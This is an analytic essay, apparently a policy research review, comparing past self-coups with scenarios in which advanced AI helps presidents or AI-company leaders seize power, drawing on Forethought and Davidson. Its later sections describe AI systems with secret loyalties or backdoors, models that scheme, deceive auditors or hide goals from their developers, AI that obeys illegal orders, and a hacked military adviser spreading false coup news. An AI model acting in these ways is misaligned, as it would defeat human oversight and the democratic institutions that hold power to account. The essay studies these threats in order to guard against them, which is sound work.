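Before the attack on the Capitol, Trump pressed Justice Department officials to say there had been irregularities, state officials to reopen their counts, and Vice President Mike Pence to set the results aside, according to Pion-Berlin and colleagues. None of them gave him what he needed, and judges rejected his fraud claims dozens of times. On 6 January 2021 his supporters interrupted the certification for several hours. The National Guard arrived late, but Congress resumed its work that evening.

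Pion-Berlin and colleagues found no evidence that the armed forces backed the attack on the US Capitol, and they describe months of friction between Trump and the military beforehand. In June 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, walked with Trump across a square that police had just cleared of protesters, and later publicly apologized. That November he said that American soldiers swear no oath to "a king or a queen, a tyrant or a dictator". Six days after the attack, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the forces that Biden would become president.

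These statements suggest that the officers would have refused an order to keep Trump in office, but he never gave one. The closest he came, in the researchers' view, was telling the acting defence secretary to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators. By then Trump had failed to win over Pence and the state officials, whose cooperation would have made soldiers less necessary. The lack of military support was only part of why the attempt failed.

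The case also only partly fits Helmke's argument. Good Authority's *Could Trump set off a constitutional crisis* suggested that a heavy midterm defeat could expose the United States to the conditions behind Latin America's crises. Trump's party lost the House of Representatives in 2018, but no self-coup followed. His incentives changed later, when he lost the presidency.

### What failure costs

The penalties for a failed self-coup vary enormously, which matters for any theory in which presidents weigh the risk of punishment.

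Yoon has received the harshest punishment. A Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and in October prosecutors asked the appeals court for the death penalty. The ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). Amnesty International's *South Korea* (2026) reports eight criminal trials against him, including the insurrection case.

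Another case has already reached the Supreme Court, which upheld a seven-year sentence in July. ICTJ's *South Korea’s Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026) explains that Yoon had denied Cabinet members their right to deliberate on martial law, falsified the proclamation to hide this, and used presidential guards to resist arrest. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut a third sentence, for sending drones into North Korea, from 30 years to 23. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports the court's finding that Yoon had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law. His lawyers maintain that the flights were a response to balloons carrying rubbish from the North.

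Castillo's legal position is much less settled. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days for conspiracy to commit rebellion. The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear appeals, and Gestión's *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena* (2026) reports that his lawyers want an acquittal or an annulment of the trial. The judges have asked prosecutors when and why conspiracy stopped being part of the original investigation. Because of that question, Romero Calle (2026), in *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena de cárcel al expresidente*, expected them to annul the sentence and order a new trial.

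The court had not ruled on the appeal by 18 November, when Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026) reported further delay. Two of Castillo's former ministers, Aníbal Torres and Willy Huerta, remained free because their sentences of more than six years take effect only if the court confirms them. Castillo has been in custody since the day of the attempt. A United Nations working group has found his detention arbitrary and recommended his release, according to Muñoz's *Grupo de Trabajo de la ONU concluye que la detención* (2026).

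Serrano went into exile in Panama, which refused to extradite him. The US Senate acquitted Trump in his impeachment trial, and federal prosecutors dropped their charges over the 2020 election after he won the presidency again in 2024. Bukele faced no lasting penalty.

So a president cannot know *C* beforehand, because it depends on who holds power afterwards, and a leader who fails can still win the next election. Harsh precedents may not deter much either. South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents in 1996 for their part in a military takeover, but both received pardons the following year. Yoon, a former prosecutor, must have known about the convictions and the pardons.

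### Whether the army decides or follows

The army explanation still looks strong when the three later cases are added to the nine democracies. Tunisia's self-coup had military support and succeeded, Peru's in 2022 lacked it and failed, and South Korea's, like El Salvador's, failed despite at least some military help. In total, four of the six supported attempts succeeded, and none of the six unsupported ones did. Military support looks close to necessary for a self-coup to succeed in a democracy, though it isn't enough.

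Military support can change during a self-coup, so its apparent effect on the outcome depends on when researchers observe it. Serrano had some backing from his generals at the start and none at the end. According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, Ecuador's President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to retire the entire Supreme Court in 2005, and Congress voted a few weeks later to depose him. The military withdrew its support and escorted him out of the palace only after he refused to leave. Both cases count as failures without military support, but the same pattern would appear if armies deserted every losing president and never influenced who lost.

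A coder could instead record the army's position on the first day. Guatemala, El Salvador, South Korea and arguably Ecuador would then count as having some military support, along with the four successes, and the success rate for supported attempts would fall to four in eight. No attempt succeeded without first-day support, so it would still be informative, but it would be a much weaker predictor.

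The definition of success adds to the problem. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count an attempt as failed only if the president gives up power. Soldiers are usually the ones who force a president out, so part of the supposed cause is almost part of the outcome. Soldiers' motives can also be hard to determine. In Gambia, Yahya Jammeh refused to accept his election defeat in December 2016, and a regional force drove him out. His army did not save him, but his soldiers may have been unwilling to help him, or unwilling to fight an army that was likely to beat them.

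Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) helps explain why soldiers might back the side they expect to win instead of deciding the outcome themselves. Singh studied ordinary coups, especially those in Ghana, and argued that they resemble coordination games more than battles or votes. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and ending up on the losing side, so each unit tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters succeed by making their victory seem inevitable, which is why they rush to seize the radio station. A convincing broadcast can matter more than the number of troops behind it.

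Suppose a commander thinks the president will win with probability *p*. Ending up on the losing side costs the commander *c*, and refusing an illegal order is worth *b* in itself, as a matter of conscience. Obeying then has an expected value of −(1 − *p*)*c*, and refusing has an expected value of *b* − *pc*. The commander obeys if

*p* > ½ + *b*/(2*c*)

With *c* = 10 and *b* = 2, the threshold is 60 percent. A commander who dislikes the order will still carry it out if the president's chance of winning seems higher than that, and will refuse an hour later if it seems to have dropped below it. If many commanders reason this way, a small public sign can change the outcome.

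Singh's argument applies reasonably well to self-coups. An incumbent already controls what coup plotters have to capture, including the official channels for giving orders and the expectation that people will obey them. That may be one reason self-coups succeed more often than ordinary coups, 73 percent of the time in Pion-Berlin and colleagues' data compared with about half. The argument also suggests why an incumbent's opponents benefit from acting quickly. Within an hour, resignations had made it clear to everyone in Lima that Castillo was alone. In Seoul, the assembly's vote gave soldiers a lawful reason to stop and evidence that Yoon was losing. His presidential guards blocked investigators who came to arrest him in early January 2025, but most stood aside when a larger force returned twelve days later.

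It also changes what Helmke's legal punishments can do. Pion-Berlin and colleagues are right that soldiers can nullify a court ruling or an impeachment by ignoring it, as they did in Peru in 1992. But a ruling can also change what soldiers expect of one another, as it probably did in Guatemala, so the courts and legislature may influence whether soldiers ignore them.

Officers' expectations about who will win are unlikely to explain all of their choices. Milley made his remark about oaths two months before the attack on the Capitol, when he had little to gain from predicting the winner. That makes it better evidence of conviction than the Joint Chiefs' message of 12 January, sent after the attempt had collapsed. In the inequality, officers like Milley have a high *b*, and if *b* is larger than *c* they refuse whatever the odds. To tell conviction from calculation in other cases, researchers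 would need records of what officers said and did in the first hours, before they could see who was ahead.

### How many people have to go along

None of these leaders seized power with soldiers alone, though some had few active helpers. Saied needed some troops at one building and a prime minister who would leave quietly. Everyone else only had to keep doing their jobs. Civil servants kept processing his decrees, and the police kept taking orders from a government that parliament had not approved. Fujimori kept most of his cabinet in 1992, and most of the public did not resist.

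For these attempts to fail, people had to actively refuse to cooperate, and those who refused were often unarmed. Serrano needed an electoral tribunal to run his election and deputies to answer his summons, but both refused. Trump's vice-president would not set aside votes for him. Yoon needed his soldiers to act quickly and forcefully, and they did not. A single refusal was rarely enough to stop the president, but each one made it safer for the next person to refuse, because the president became less likely to win.

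Success in a democracy has therefore depended on many people's cooperation, but mostly on passive cooperation, which a popular president can get easily. Active cooperation was harder to do without. In each successful seizure, some soldiers had to be willing to keep legislators out of the legislature. The closest substitute for soldiers was Trump's crowd, which stopped Congress for an afternoon but could not hold the Capitol overnight.

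## The case that AI will mostly help leaders already in office

Fujimori and Saied each needed soldiers who would turn legislators away, and Castillo failed within hours partly because he had none. Advanced AI might let a leader do without such soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the AI strategy researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out this worry most fully. It examines AI-enabled power grabs, in which one person or a small group illegitimately seizes state power with decisive help from advanced AI.

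Even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that could do these jobs might have singular loyalty, meaning that their developers openly build them to put obedience to one leader or a small group ahead of the law. Forethought names two further dangers, hidden loyalties and exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else has, but company leaders are probably better placed than leaders in office to exploit those.

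In its report, Forethought lists heads of state as a threat alongside military officials and the leaders of AI projects, but does not claim that incumbents are the main threat. The argument that AI will mostly help people already in office has to be put together from parts of that report and from later work, much of it by legal scholars.

### What a head of state starts with

A president can openly ask for the army's machines to obey him, whereas a company director who wanted this would have to hide it. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and the government decides what equipment they buy and on what terms. Emergency powers let the executive act without waiting for a vote. A president can also give a respectable public reason for demanding obedient machines, since few people want weapons that disregard civilian command.

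In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025), Davidson described a president doing all this "in plain sight", with a claim to legitimacy at each step. He also thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but "executive coups" less well, and Svolik's results on ageing democracies suggest the same. Davidson uses "executive coup" to mean a self-coup, but the process he describes is mostly gradual, which makes it closer to an incumbent takeover. In August 2025 he gave Venezuela and Hungary as examples, though Hungarian voters removed Orbán eight months later.

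AI could also change a president's incentives. In the earlier inequality for when a president attacks, loyal machines raise *p*, the chance of success. They may also lower *C*, the president's loss if the attack fails, because a leader is hard to arrest if his guards never stand aside, whereas most of Yoon's eventually did. In the earlier example, a president with a modest deal on offer needed a better than 60 percent chance of success. If *C* falls from 10 to 2, that threshold drops to about 33 percent.

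### Armed forces that do not refuse

In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. When the head of state gives illegal orders, the robots sometimes carry them out.

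Soldiers can refuse a leader's orders, and that check weakens when machines replace them. A machine has no conscience or fear of ending up on the losing side unless somebody builds these in. It also doesn't need to wait to see what other units do, so a court ruling or hostile crowd that would make soldiers hesitate may have no effect on it.

The leader would not need to automate the whole army. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of the forces could be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing by default in a crisis. He was talking about hidden loyalties, but the same reasoning applies to open ones. Designing machines to refuse to join a self-coup is therefore an incomplete safeguard, because a machine that only refuses does nothing to stop it. Saied's self-coup relied on that kind of inaction.

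Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control over the military, but he is not confident that its text would forbid a robot army that obeys only the president. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If the armed forces continued this practice with machines that have no operators, nobody would check that the machines acted legally.

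Generals may well see the danger, and Forethought expects them to be cautious. But it argues that a government facing a dangerous rival may fear losing a war more than it fears a coup that sounds speculative. That worry is reasonable for the United States or China, but it applies much less to Peru or El Salvador, where a president would need some other excuse for rushing.

Davidson thinks singular loyalty in the military would be enough for a power grab, even without brilliant strategic advice. He expects a president with such a military to use little force, because looking legitimate helps. In his scenario, the president ignores one check on presidential power after another, drones disperse protesters, and officials who refuse to cooperate lose their jobs.

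MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists the self-coup among the ways someone could seize an automated army, and adds that the same technology would help a leader stay in power. Human supporters can change their minds, but a regime could store a copy of a loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce from it. Leaders who overstayed in the past had to keep at least some allies content, and a leader with an AI workforce would need fewer of them.

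### Officials, and laws that nobody had time to enforce

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that the real limit on American presidents has always been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly 3 million federal employees, who can delay, misread or quietly ignore instructions. Rozenshtein suggests that a president could train a model on their own speeches, orders and social media posts, then run every memo through it to check that officials are following the president's wishes. Presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues, but the model could apply their preferences to others, such as wetlands permits and organic labels.

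The US executive branch has already used AI to assess its own officials, a modest precedent that falls far short of using AI to run a ministry. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge from their weekly reports whether their work was critical.

Replacing officials with AI would weaken two checks on a leader, officials' discretion and their willingness to talk. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that American officials who refuse illegal orders have some protection against dismissal, while those who obey them may face prosecution under a later president. Insiders also exposed the abuses at Abu Ghraib and leaked the Pentagon Papers. An AI agent has none of these incentives by default, and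 its developers will have built it to keep government secrets. Forethought is especially concerned about AI replacing staff in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Guatemala's electoral tribunal, for example, helped to stop Serrano's self-coup.

Cheap AI labour would help incumbents even if every official were loyal. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds every visa overstay in the United States and generates an enforcement action for each. Legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases, so full enforcement would punish far more people than they intended. He reports that Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing video, lets 20 people do what once took 2,000.

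Rozenshtein worries mainly about laws being enforced against everyone, and notes that this might satisfy the constitutional demand for equal treatment. Forethought is more worried about laws being enforced against opponents, which would be more useful to an incumbent. A government that can find a real offence in almost anyone's records can prosecute its critics and leave its allies alone, and each case would look sound on its own. Staff shortages used to limit this, as did prosecutors, who had to choose their cases and could decline the political ones.

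These changes may take a while. In May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that AI had not yet transformed the executive branch, and that governments are famously slow and clumsy at adopting software. They still expect AI to do so, under this administration or a later one.

### Surveillance systems already in use

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, provide some evidence from systems that police, armies and city governments have actually used or tested. They compared six across ten stages, from the original idea to the present state, and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices:

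| System | Country | Purpose | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sfera | Russia | Paying for the Moscow metro by face scan | Authorities used it to identify and detain protesters |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Policing in Xinjiang | It combines medical, location and communications data on Uyghurs, and simple rules determine detentions |
| Lavender | Israel | Selecting military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
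| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Police operators have wide discretion and little regulation |
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading licence plates | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits are ineffective |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | In testing, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |

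Sfera is the most relevant to incumbents. Moscow introduced it as a convenience for passengers, but by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents for protesting. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before any demonstration had begun. Crowds helped Vizcarra in Lima and the legislators in Seoul, and a person in a crowd used to be fairly anonymous. Systems like Sfera weaken that anonymity without robots or a superhuman strategist.

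Human review may not be much of a safeguard, judging by the Israeli military's use of Lavender. The military says that analysts verify whether each target meets legal criteria. But according to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts under pressure to meet performance standards checked only whether the target was male. Reviews in a tax office or a police force could be just as cursory, even if the law required a person to approve every decision.

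The study cannot show that AI favours incumbents overall. It covers only six systems, which the researchers chose because they involved surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. The researchers looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work. None of the six systems helped a leader seize power. A private company runs the Flock network, and the people Lavender marked as targets were not the Israeli government's domestic opponents.

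Amsterdam is also a counterexample. Officials there tested SlimmeCheck, let outsiders evaluate it, and scrapped it after audits found bias and the test data showed it did worse than the existing process. The city could do this partly because it had little to lose. A president who relied on such a system to watch rivals would be less willing to publish the results.

### The executive-coup scenario

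Forethought's scenario of an executive coup combines several of these mechanisms and runs as follows:

1. A head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new government agency, citing national security.
2. He gains exclusive personal access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis.
3. His party wins landslide victories with the help of AI-designed messages and influence campaigns.
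4. He uses the systems to watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents.
5. The systems carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. He blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.
6. He dissolves the legislature and replaces it with his own governing body, and nobody can mount serious opposition.

Much of this could be legal until the cyberattack. It is a gradual takeover, without military robots, that ends in a self-coup, and coders using the strict definition would probably date it to the last step. By the time the leader dissolves the legislature, the people who would have objected have been voted out, have lost in court or no longer have an audience.

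The first step needs the most cooperation. AI companies would have to give up control of their work, and a legislature would probably have to fund the new agency. Unless they agree, the leader does not get exclusive access, and the later steps become much harder.

The landslides are also uncertain. Forethought concedes that it is unclear how much better than people AI would be at campaigning. Davidson told Filan that two studies had surprised him by finding AI nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive humans, though he could not recall the details. He expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because feedback in politics is much slower and messier. He also doubted that exclusive access would be enough by itself. He thought the obvious use for it would be to work out how to get loyal systems into the army and other institutions.

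However, a leader may not need a landslide. A small advantage in persuasion could matter a great deal in a close election if the rules favour the winner, as Hungary's did.

The fifth step depends on courts accepting the emergency. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 continuing national emergencies in the United States and argues that courts usually defer to presidents who invoke national security. Most past crises ended, but if hostile states can use AI to attack power grids and banks at any time, the threat may never fully end, and surveillance introduced for one attack will still be running at the next. This step therefore weakens two checks, judicial review and the expectation that emergency powers are temporary.

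The speed of AI systems further weakens judicial review. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that these systems may finish an unlawful action before a court can order them to stop, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards. Legislatures may also have too little time to act. South Korea's National Assembly had time to vote down martial law only because soldiers were slow and half-hearted, and machines that sealed the building in ten minutes could have prevented the vote.

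### Revenue that does not depend on citizens

Political scientists use "resource curse" to describe, among other things, how governments that depend on oil or mineral revenue tend to become less accountable. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep people working and reasonably content. That reason is weaker when the government can pay for police and favours with oil revenue instead of taxes.

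Forethought suggests that AI could have a similar effect. If a few AI projects generate enormous revenue, a government could tax them instead of its citizens. Citizens would also lose some of their power to resist, because strikes achieve little when machines can do the work.

Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's work and spending. A general strike that halves this income costs the government 40 percent of its revenue, a loss few governments could bear for long. If AI projects come to supply most of the revenue and the people's share falls to 20 percent, the same strike costs only 10 percent. Workers and taxpayers would then have less bargaining power, which is a check on the government even between elections.

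Svolik found that new democracies rich in natural resources were more prone to takeovers, which gives the analogy some support. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the effect probably depends on the institutions already in place. The analogy also assumes that the leader controls the source of the money. An oil state can own its wells, but a president who relied on taxes from two or three AI companies would have to keep their directors happy, and the directors could demand a good deal in return. This mechanism would weaken ordinary citizens, but it might strengthen company leaders as much as the president.

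### Consolidation compared with a coup

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), a technical paper on a different subject, offers the closest comparison. It studies how a government could lose the ability to stop its own AI workloads. Sahoo and Shenk analyse by hand an invented system of five AI agents, each with a few permissions. Starting from normal conditions, no single agent can defeat a lawful order to stop a workload, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents can.

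In an appendix, they discuss what such a failure might mean politically. They distinguish a coup, which displaces the executive, from authoritarian consolidation, in which the executive or the security services use AI to reduce opposition and accountability. They write that consolidation is "probably more plausible" because it does not require a combination of agents acting by themselves, and because modern democracies more often erode through executive aggrandizement than fall to coups.

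Sahoo and Shenk take this judgement from the literature on backsliding, including Bermeo's work, and their five-agent model does not test it, so they add little independent evidence for it. They also do not compare presidents with company leaders. They insist that "political power is not stored in a data centre", since officials, commanders and the companies that run the machines still have to decide whether to comply. The official whose order fails in their model is the lawful executive, which suggests that an incumbent who relies on machines to run the state may find that they do not carry out orders.

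Davidson discusses a related problem in the interview with Filan. A president who knew that an AI system was unreliable would be unwise to give it control of an army. But if the system only appeared loyal, the self-coup could still succeed, and the system might displace the president later. Fear of being displaced may deter a careful leader, but it would not protect the legislature from a leader who ignored the risk.

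Davidson thinks the danger is greatest in states that are already fairly autocratic, such as Russia and China, where the leader is at least halfway through the process. There, AI would mostly strengthen power the leader already has, so it could help incumbents greatly without producing many new seizures to count. This fits the historical lists, in which dictatorships account for most self-coups.

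### Setting limits before the machines arrive

Forethought proposes rules that would remove much of incumbents' advantage from AI. It says AI systems should follow the law, and government systems should not serve partisan interests. No one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and large operations might need approval from several officials. Autonomous weapons might be barred from firing on citizens at home, and humans should have a hard-coded switch to turn them off.

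Someone has to impose these rules on a government that may not want them. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require its own approval before the executive deploys powerful systems, and could let emergencies lapse after 30 or 60 days. But he notes that a president can veto such a law, interpret it narrowly or classify the systems it covers. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces officials with loyal AI despite resignations and protests, and judges under pressure allow it.

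Suppliers have some power too, because a government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service by itself, but it can buy from someone else. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama, since anyone can download and run it. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several independent projects, so that no one company can plant a hidden loyalty in all of it. This is a sensible precaution against ambitious company directors, but it also makes it easier for a president to drop any supplier that insists on awkward terms, so it may leave an ambitious president less restrained.

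AI that refuses unlawful orders would be the most direct protection, and it would probably work best against the most blatant seizures of power. Such an AI should have refused an order to surround Peru's Congress in 1992, for example. El Salvador is a harder case, because an AI that deferred to courts would have accepted the 2021 ruling that let Bukele run again. Like the strict definition of a self-coup, law-following AI depends on institutions that an incumbent may already have captured.

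Forethought considers several ways to handle such cases and finds a problem with each. If AI systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, the writers gain too much power. If they defer completely to a committee or a court, its members could stage a coup themselves. If they interpret only the text, someone may find a loophole nobody anticipated. The best available advice is to test the systems on a very large number of strange and controversial cases before deploying them. Testing would catch many errors, but it cannot settle who is right when a president and a supreme court each claim the law is on their side.

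A determined leader might also remove the limits. Forethought accepts this but argues that many leaders are opportunists who would take power if it were easy and would not fight for years to make it possible. Fujimori and Castillo do not fit that description well, since both acted during serious conflicts with Congress. It may fit a popular president with a majority, who would have less need for an obedient army but might be tempted to use one.

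### When opponents have AI too

Opponents of an incumbent could use AI to draft lawsuits, expose propaganda and plan campaigns. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest developing tools to help Congress legislate faster and to give courts expertise comparable to the executive's. They also ask whether developers could build government AI that automatically complies with court orders or reports abuses to Congress.

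They nevertheless expect the executive to gain more, because it has a single leader and far more tasks to automate, whereas Congress has hundreds of members who are mostly loyal to their parties. Surveillance also favors the executive. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it could help expose coup plotters. That would protect an elected government from its generals, but not from a self-coup, because the incumbent planning it would receive the surveillance reports.

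Filan put the objection to Davidson, asking why other people's AI would not stop a president's. Davidson replied that opponents cannot install their software on the army's robots, and that their systems can give advice but have no legal authority to issue permits, freeze accounts or command troops. The objection is therefore stronger when the contest is over votes and arguments than when the leader controls the machines that carry out decisions. Better lawyers would not have helped Peru's Congress in 1992, because nobody was willing to enforce its vote against Fujimori.

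## The case that company leaders and others outside high office are the greater danger

The argument that the greater danger comes from people outside high office, especially the leaders of the projects that develop the strongest AI, rests mainly on their access to the technology. The company that wrote the software for an army's robots can put its own software on them, which a president's opponents cannot do. Forethought does not rank these leaders against heads of state or military officials. It does say that an AI system with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent principal, would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI project, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also be behind it.

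### Why companies have rarely overthrown governments

History gives little reason to worry about companies. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 AXRP interview with Filan, Davidson could offer only the "banana republics" as a precedent. These were poor countries where rich American companies interfered. The best-known case was a coup, but even there the companies relied on soldiers to carry it out.

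Filan asked why arms manufacturers have never tried to seize power, since they make the fighter planes. Davidson answered that a manufacturer needs soldiers to use its weapons, and soldiers get their training and their commitment to the law from the armed forces. Armed forces also buy from many manufacturers, so several would have to conspire. AI could remove both obstacles, because autonomous weapons need no soldiers, and the two or three companies with the strongest AI might design most of the weapons.

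Filan also mentioned Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose company Wagner supplied mercenaries to Russia. In June 2023 Prigozhin sent a column of them toward Moscow, but called off the march within a day. He had thousands of armed men, which no technology executive has, but the regular army did not join him.

### How AI could replace soldiers and officials

Exclusive access to the strongest AI could give an outsider the equivalent of a large staff of planners, lawyers, hackers and weapons designers. Forethought expects that fewer companies will be able to afford the most advanced systems, and that fewer people inside each company will be able to use them without restrictions.

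The capability gap between companies could widen even if the followers never fall further behind in time. Suppose the second-best company is six months behind the best. If some measure of capability doubles every three months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 4. If AI takes over the research and the doubling time drops to one month, a six-month lead becomes a factor of 64.

A company's chief executive could demand a version of its AI without safeguards, citing productivity or legal risk, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Once AI does the research, the company may not need most of its researchers, who are also the people most likely to notice something wrong. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no law required companies to disclose how capable their internal models were. California, New York and Illinois have since passed transparency laws, but these laws depend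 heavily on what companies choose to tell the state.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts part of this argument. Angelo (2026) reported that he was uneasy about how suddenly and accidentally power had concentrated in the AI industry. But in August, according to Fortune (2026), he said that AI's need for computing power tends to concentrate economic power but does not mean that only one or a few companies will survive. If he is right, exclusive access may never become extreme.

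AI systems secretly loyal to a company's chief executive would solve the outsider's other problem, the lack of anyone in the army or the ministries who will obey. If a government fills those institutions with such systems, the executive does not need to recruit anybody. Forethought worries most that each generation of AI could pass the loyalty to the next inside the company, long before any military buyer tests the product. Auditors might miss it because their own AI is weaker or because the company does not show them enough. Secretly loyal systems could also do poor work for everyone else and give the executive's opponents bad advice.

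Weaker forms of tampering already exist. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish models with a built-in political bias, models that misbehave when triggered, and models that scheme on someone's behalf without any trigger. They judged in June that AI was not yet capable of such scheming but might be soon, and models have improved quickly since. They also report that 64 percent of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Most of this use is probably office work with no authority attached, but it shows how readily officials adopt systems whose training they cannot inspect.

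### The project leader who replaces the president

Forethought combines these dangers in a story about a fictional project leader, Dr. Nathan Reeves. In 2030 the US government brings the most advanced AI development and its computing power under one authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Reeves to run it. Once the AI can improve itself, he gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him.

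Reeves fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organization has AI good enough to detect this, and the armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

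In Guatemala, the electoral tribunal and the deputies could refuse to help Serrano. Nobody can refuse Reeves in the same way, because the researchers who might have objected have gone by the time he does anything clearly illegal. The government makes his coup possible through much earlier mistakes. It gives him very broad authority, lets him dispense with his staff, and then relies on his project for its military AI.

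Unlike a successful self-coup, this seizure would appear in leader-exit data, as an irregular exit for the president and an irregular entry for Reeves. It would also be a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, since the head of a government project is part of the state elite.

The chief executive of a private company might not meet that definition. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, then most other work, and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of small drones, uses the drones against key officials, and takes over as head of state. Exit data would record the fall of the government, but a list limited to coups by soldiers and state elites might leave out the takeover.

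Exit data could therefore make company leaders look like the whole problem, even if AI helped just as many incumbents to seize power.

Military officers are also outside high political office, and they might not need robots to seize power. Forethought imagines a few officers hacking an AI adviser that most military personnel consult, and making it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The coup plotters Singh describes used radio stations to do this, but an adviser that people already trust could be more convincing. Its message would raise every commander's estimate of *p* at the same moment in the earlier inequality for deciding whether to obey.

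### A coup too fast to stop

The most extreme version of the argument assumes superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. On this view, AI takes over AI research, so a small lead keeps growing. The leading developer's AI then designs weapons and defenses that rivals cannot match, and the developer can disable those rivals with little loss to itself.

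This argument is usually made about rival countries, but Amadori and colleagues point out that the same advantage would work at home, where whoever controlled the system could stage a "snap coup" against their own government. The person in control might be a hacker, or an engineer who had planted a backdoor, rather than the state that thought it owned the system. Opponents of a snap coup might have a few hours to organize, whereas Orbán's opponents had sixteen years and four elections to contest.

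The argument requires that superintelligence arrives, that one group gets it well ahead of the others, and that the group can control it. If the group cannot control it, the AI takes power instead. The argument points to companies mainly because they build these systems and use them first, but a president with personal control of such a system could also use it to seize power.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei, who runs an AI company, warned of "a surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors", although his main example was a government with a drone army. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which he discussed authoritarian governments and then called AI companies "the next tier of risk". He pointed out that these companies run large data centers, know best how to use their models, and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of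 users. He therefore still ranked some governments above companies as a risk. He may be underrating the risk from his own industry, although he had little to gain by raising the subject.

People who want power can also pressure, co-opt or infiltrate an AI company instead of owning one. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to its own staff and selected organizations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The precaution was sensible, but it meant that a few people at a private company decided who could use a powerful tool and who could prepare for it. A faction that won those people over, such as a group of officers, a foreign service or the president's own staff, might be able to disrupt a government at a critical moment with far fewer supporters than a coup used to need.

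### What would make it hard for a company

Davidson told AXRP that a company has exclusive access to its own AI by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily to get it. But he also said the company would have to keep any secret loyalty in the AI hidden, possibly for years. Someone could discover the loyalty five years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. Training also leaves records, and employees may run checks of their own. Davidson thinks that for most of a period of very rapid AI progress, a company considering a secret loyalty might conclude that it would probably get caught.

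The systems that control weapons would also have to be loyal to the same few people. A general-purpose model is unlikely to control every drone directly. Davidson expects hundreds of specialized systems, and the company's AI would have to design them all to ultimately obey those people. Military contractors might review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. He thinks designing the systems this way may prove too difficult.

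Filan suggested another deterrent, which is that a company able to train a model to hide its loyalty from everyone else should worry that the model is hiding goals from the company too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have much better tests than outside auditors and would have taught the model to pass only the auditors' tests. Filan replied that a coup would also require putting the model into the armed forces faster than a cautious company would choose. Davidson agreed that this might stop a company that took the problem seriously, but he expects many companies to deploy their AI widely anyway.

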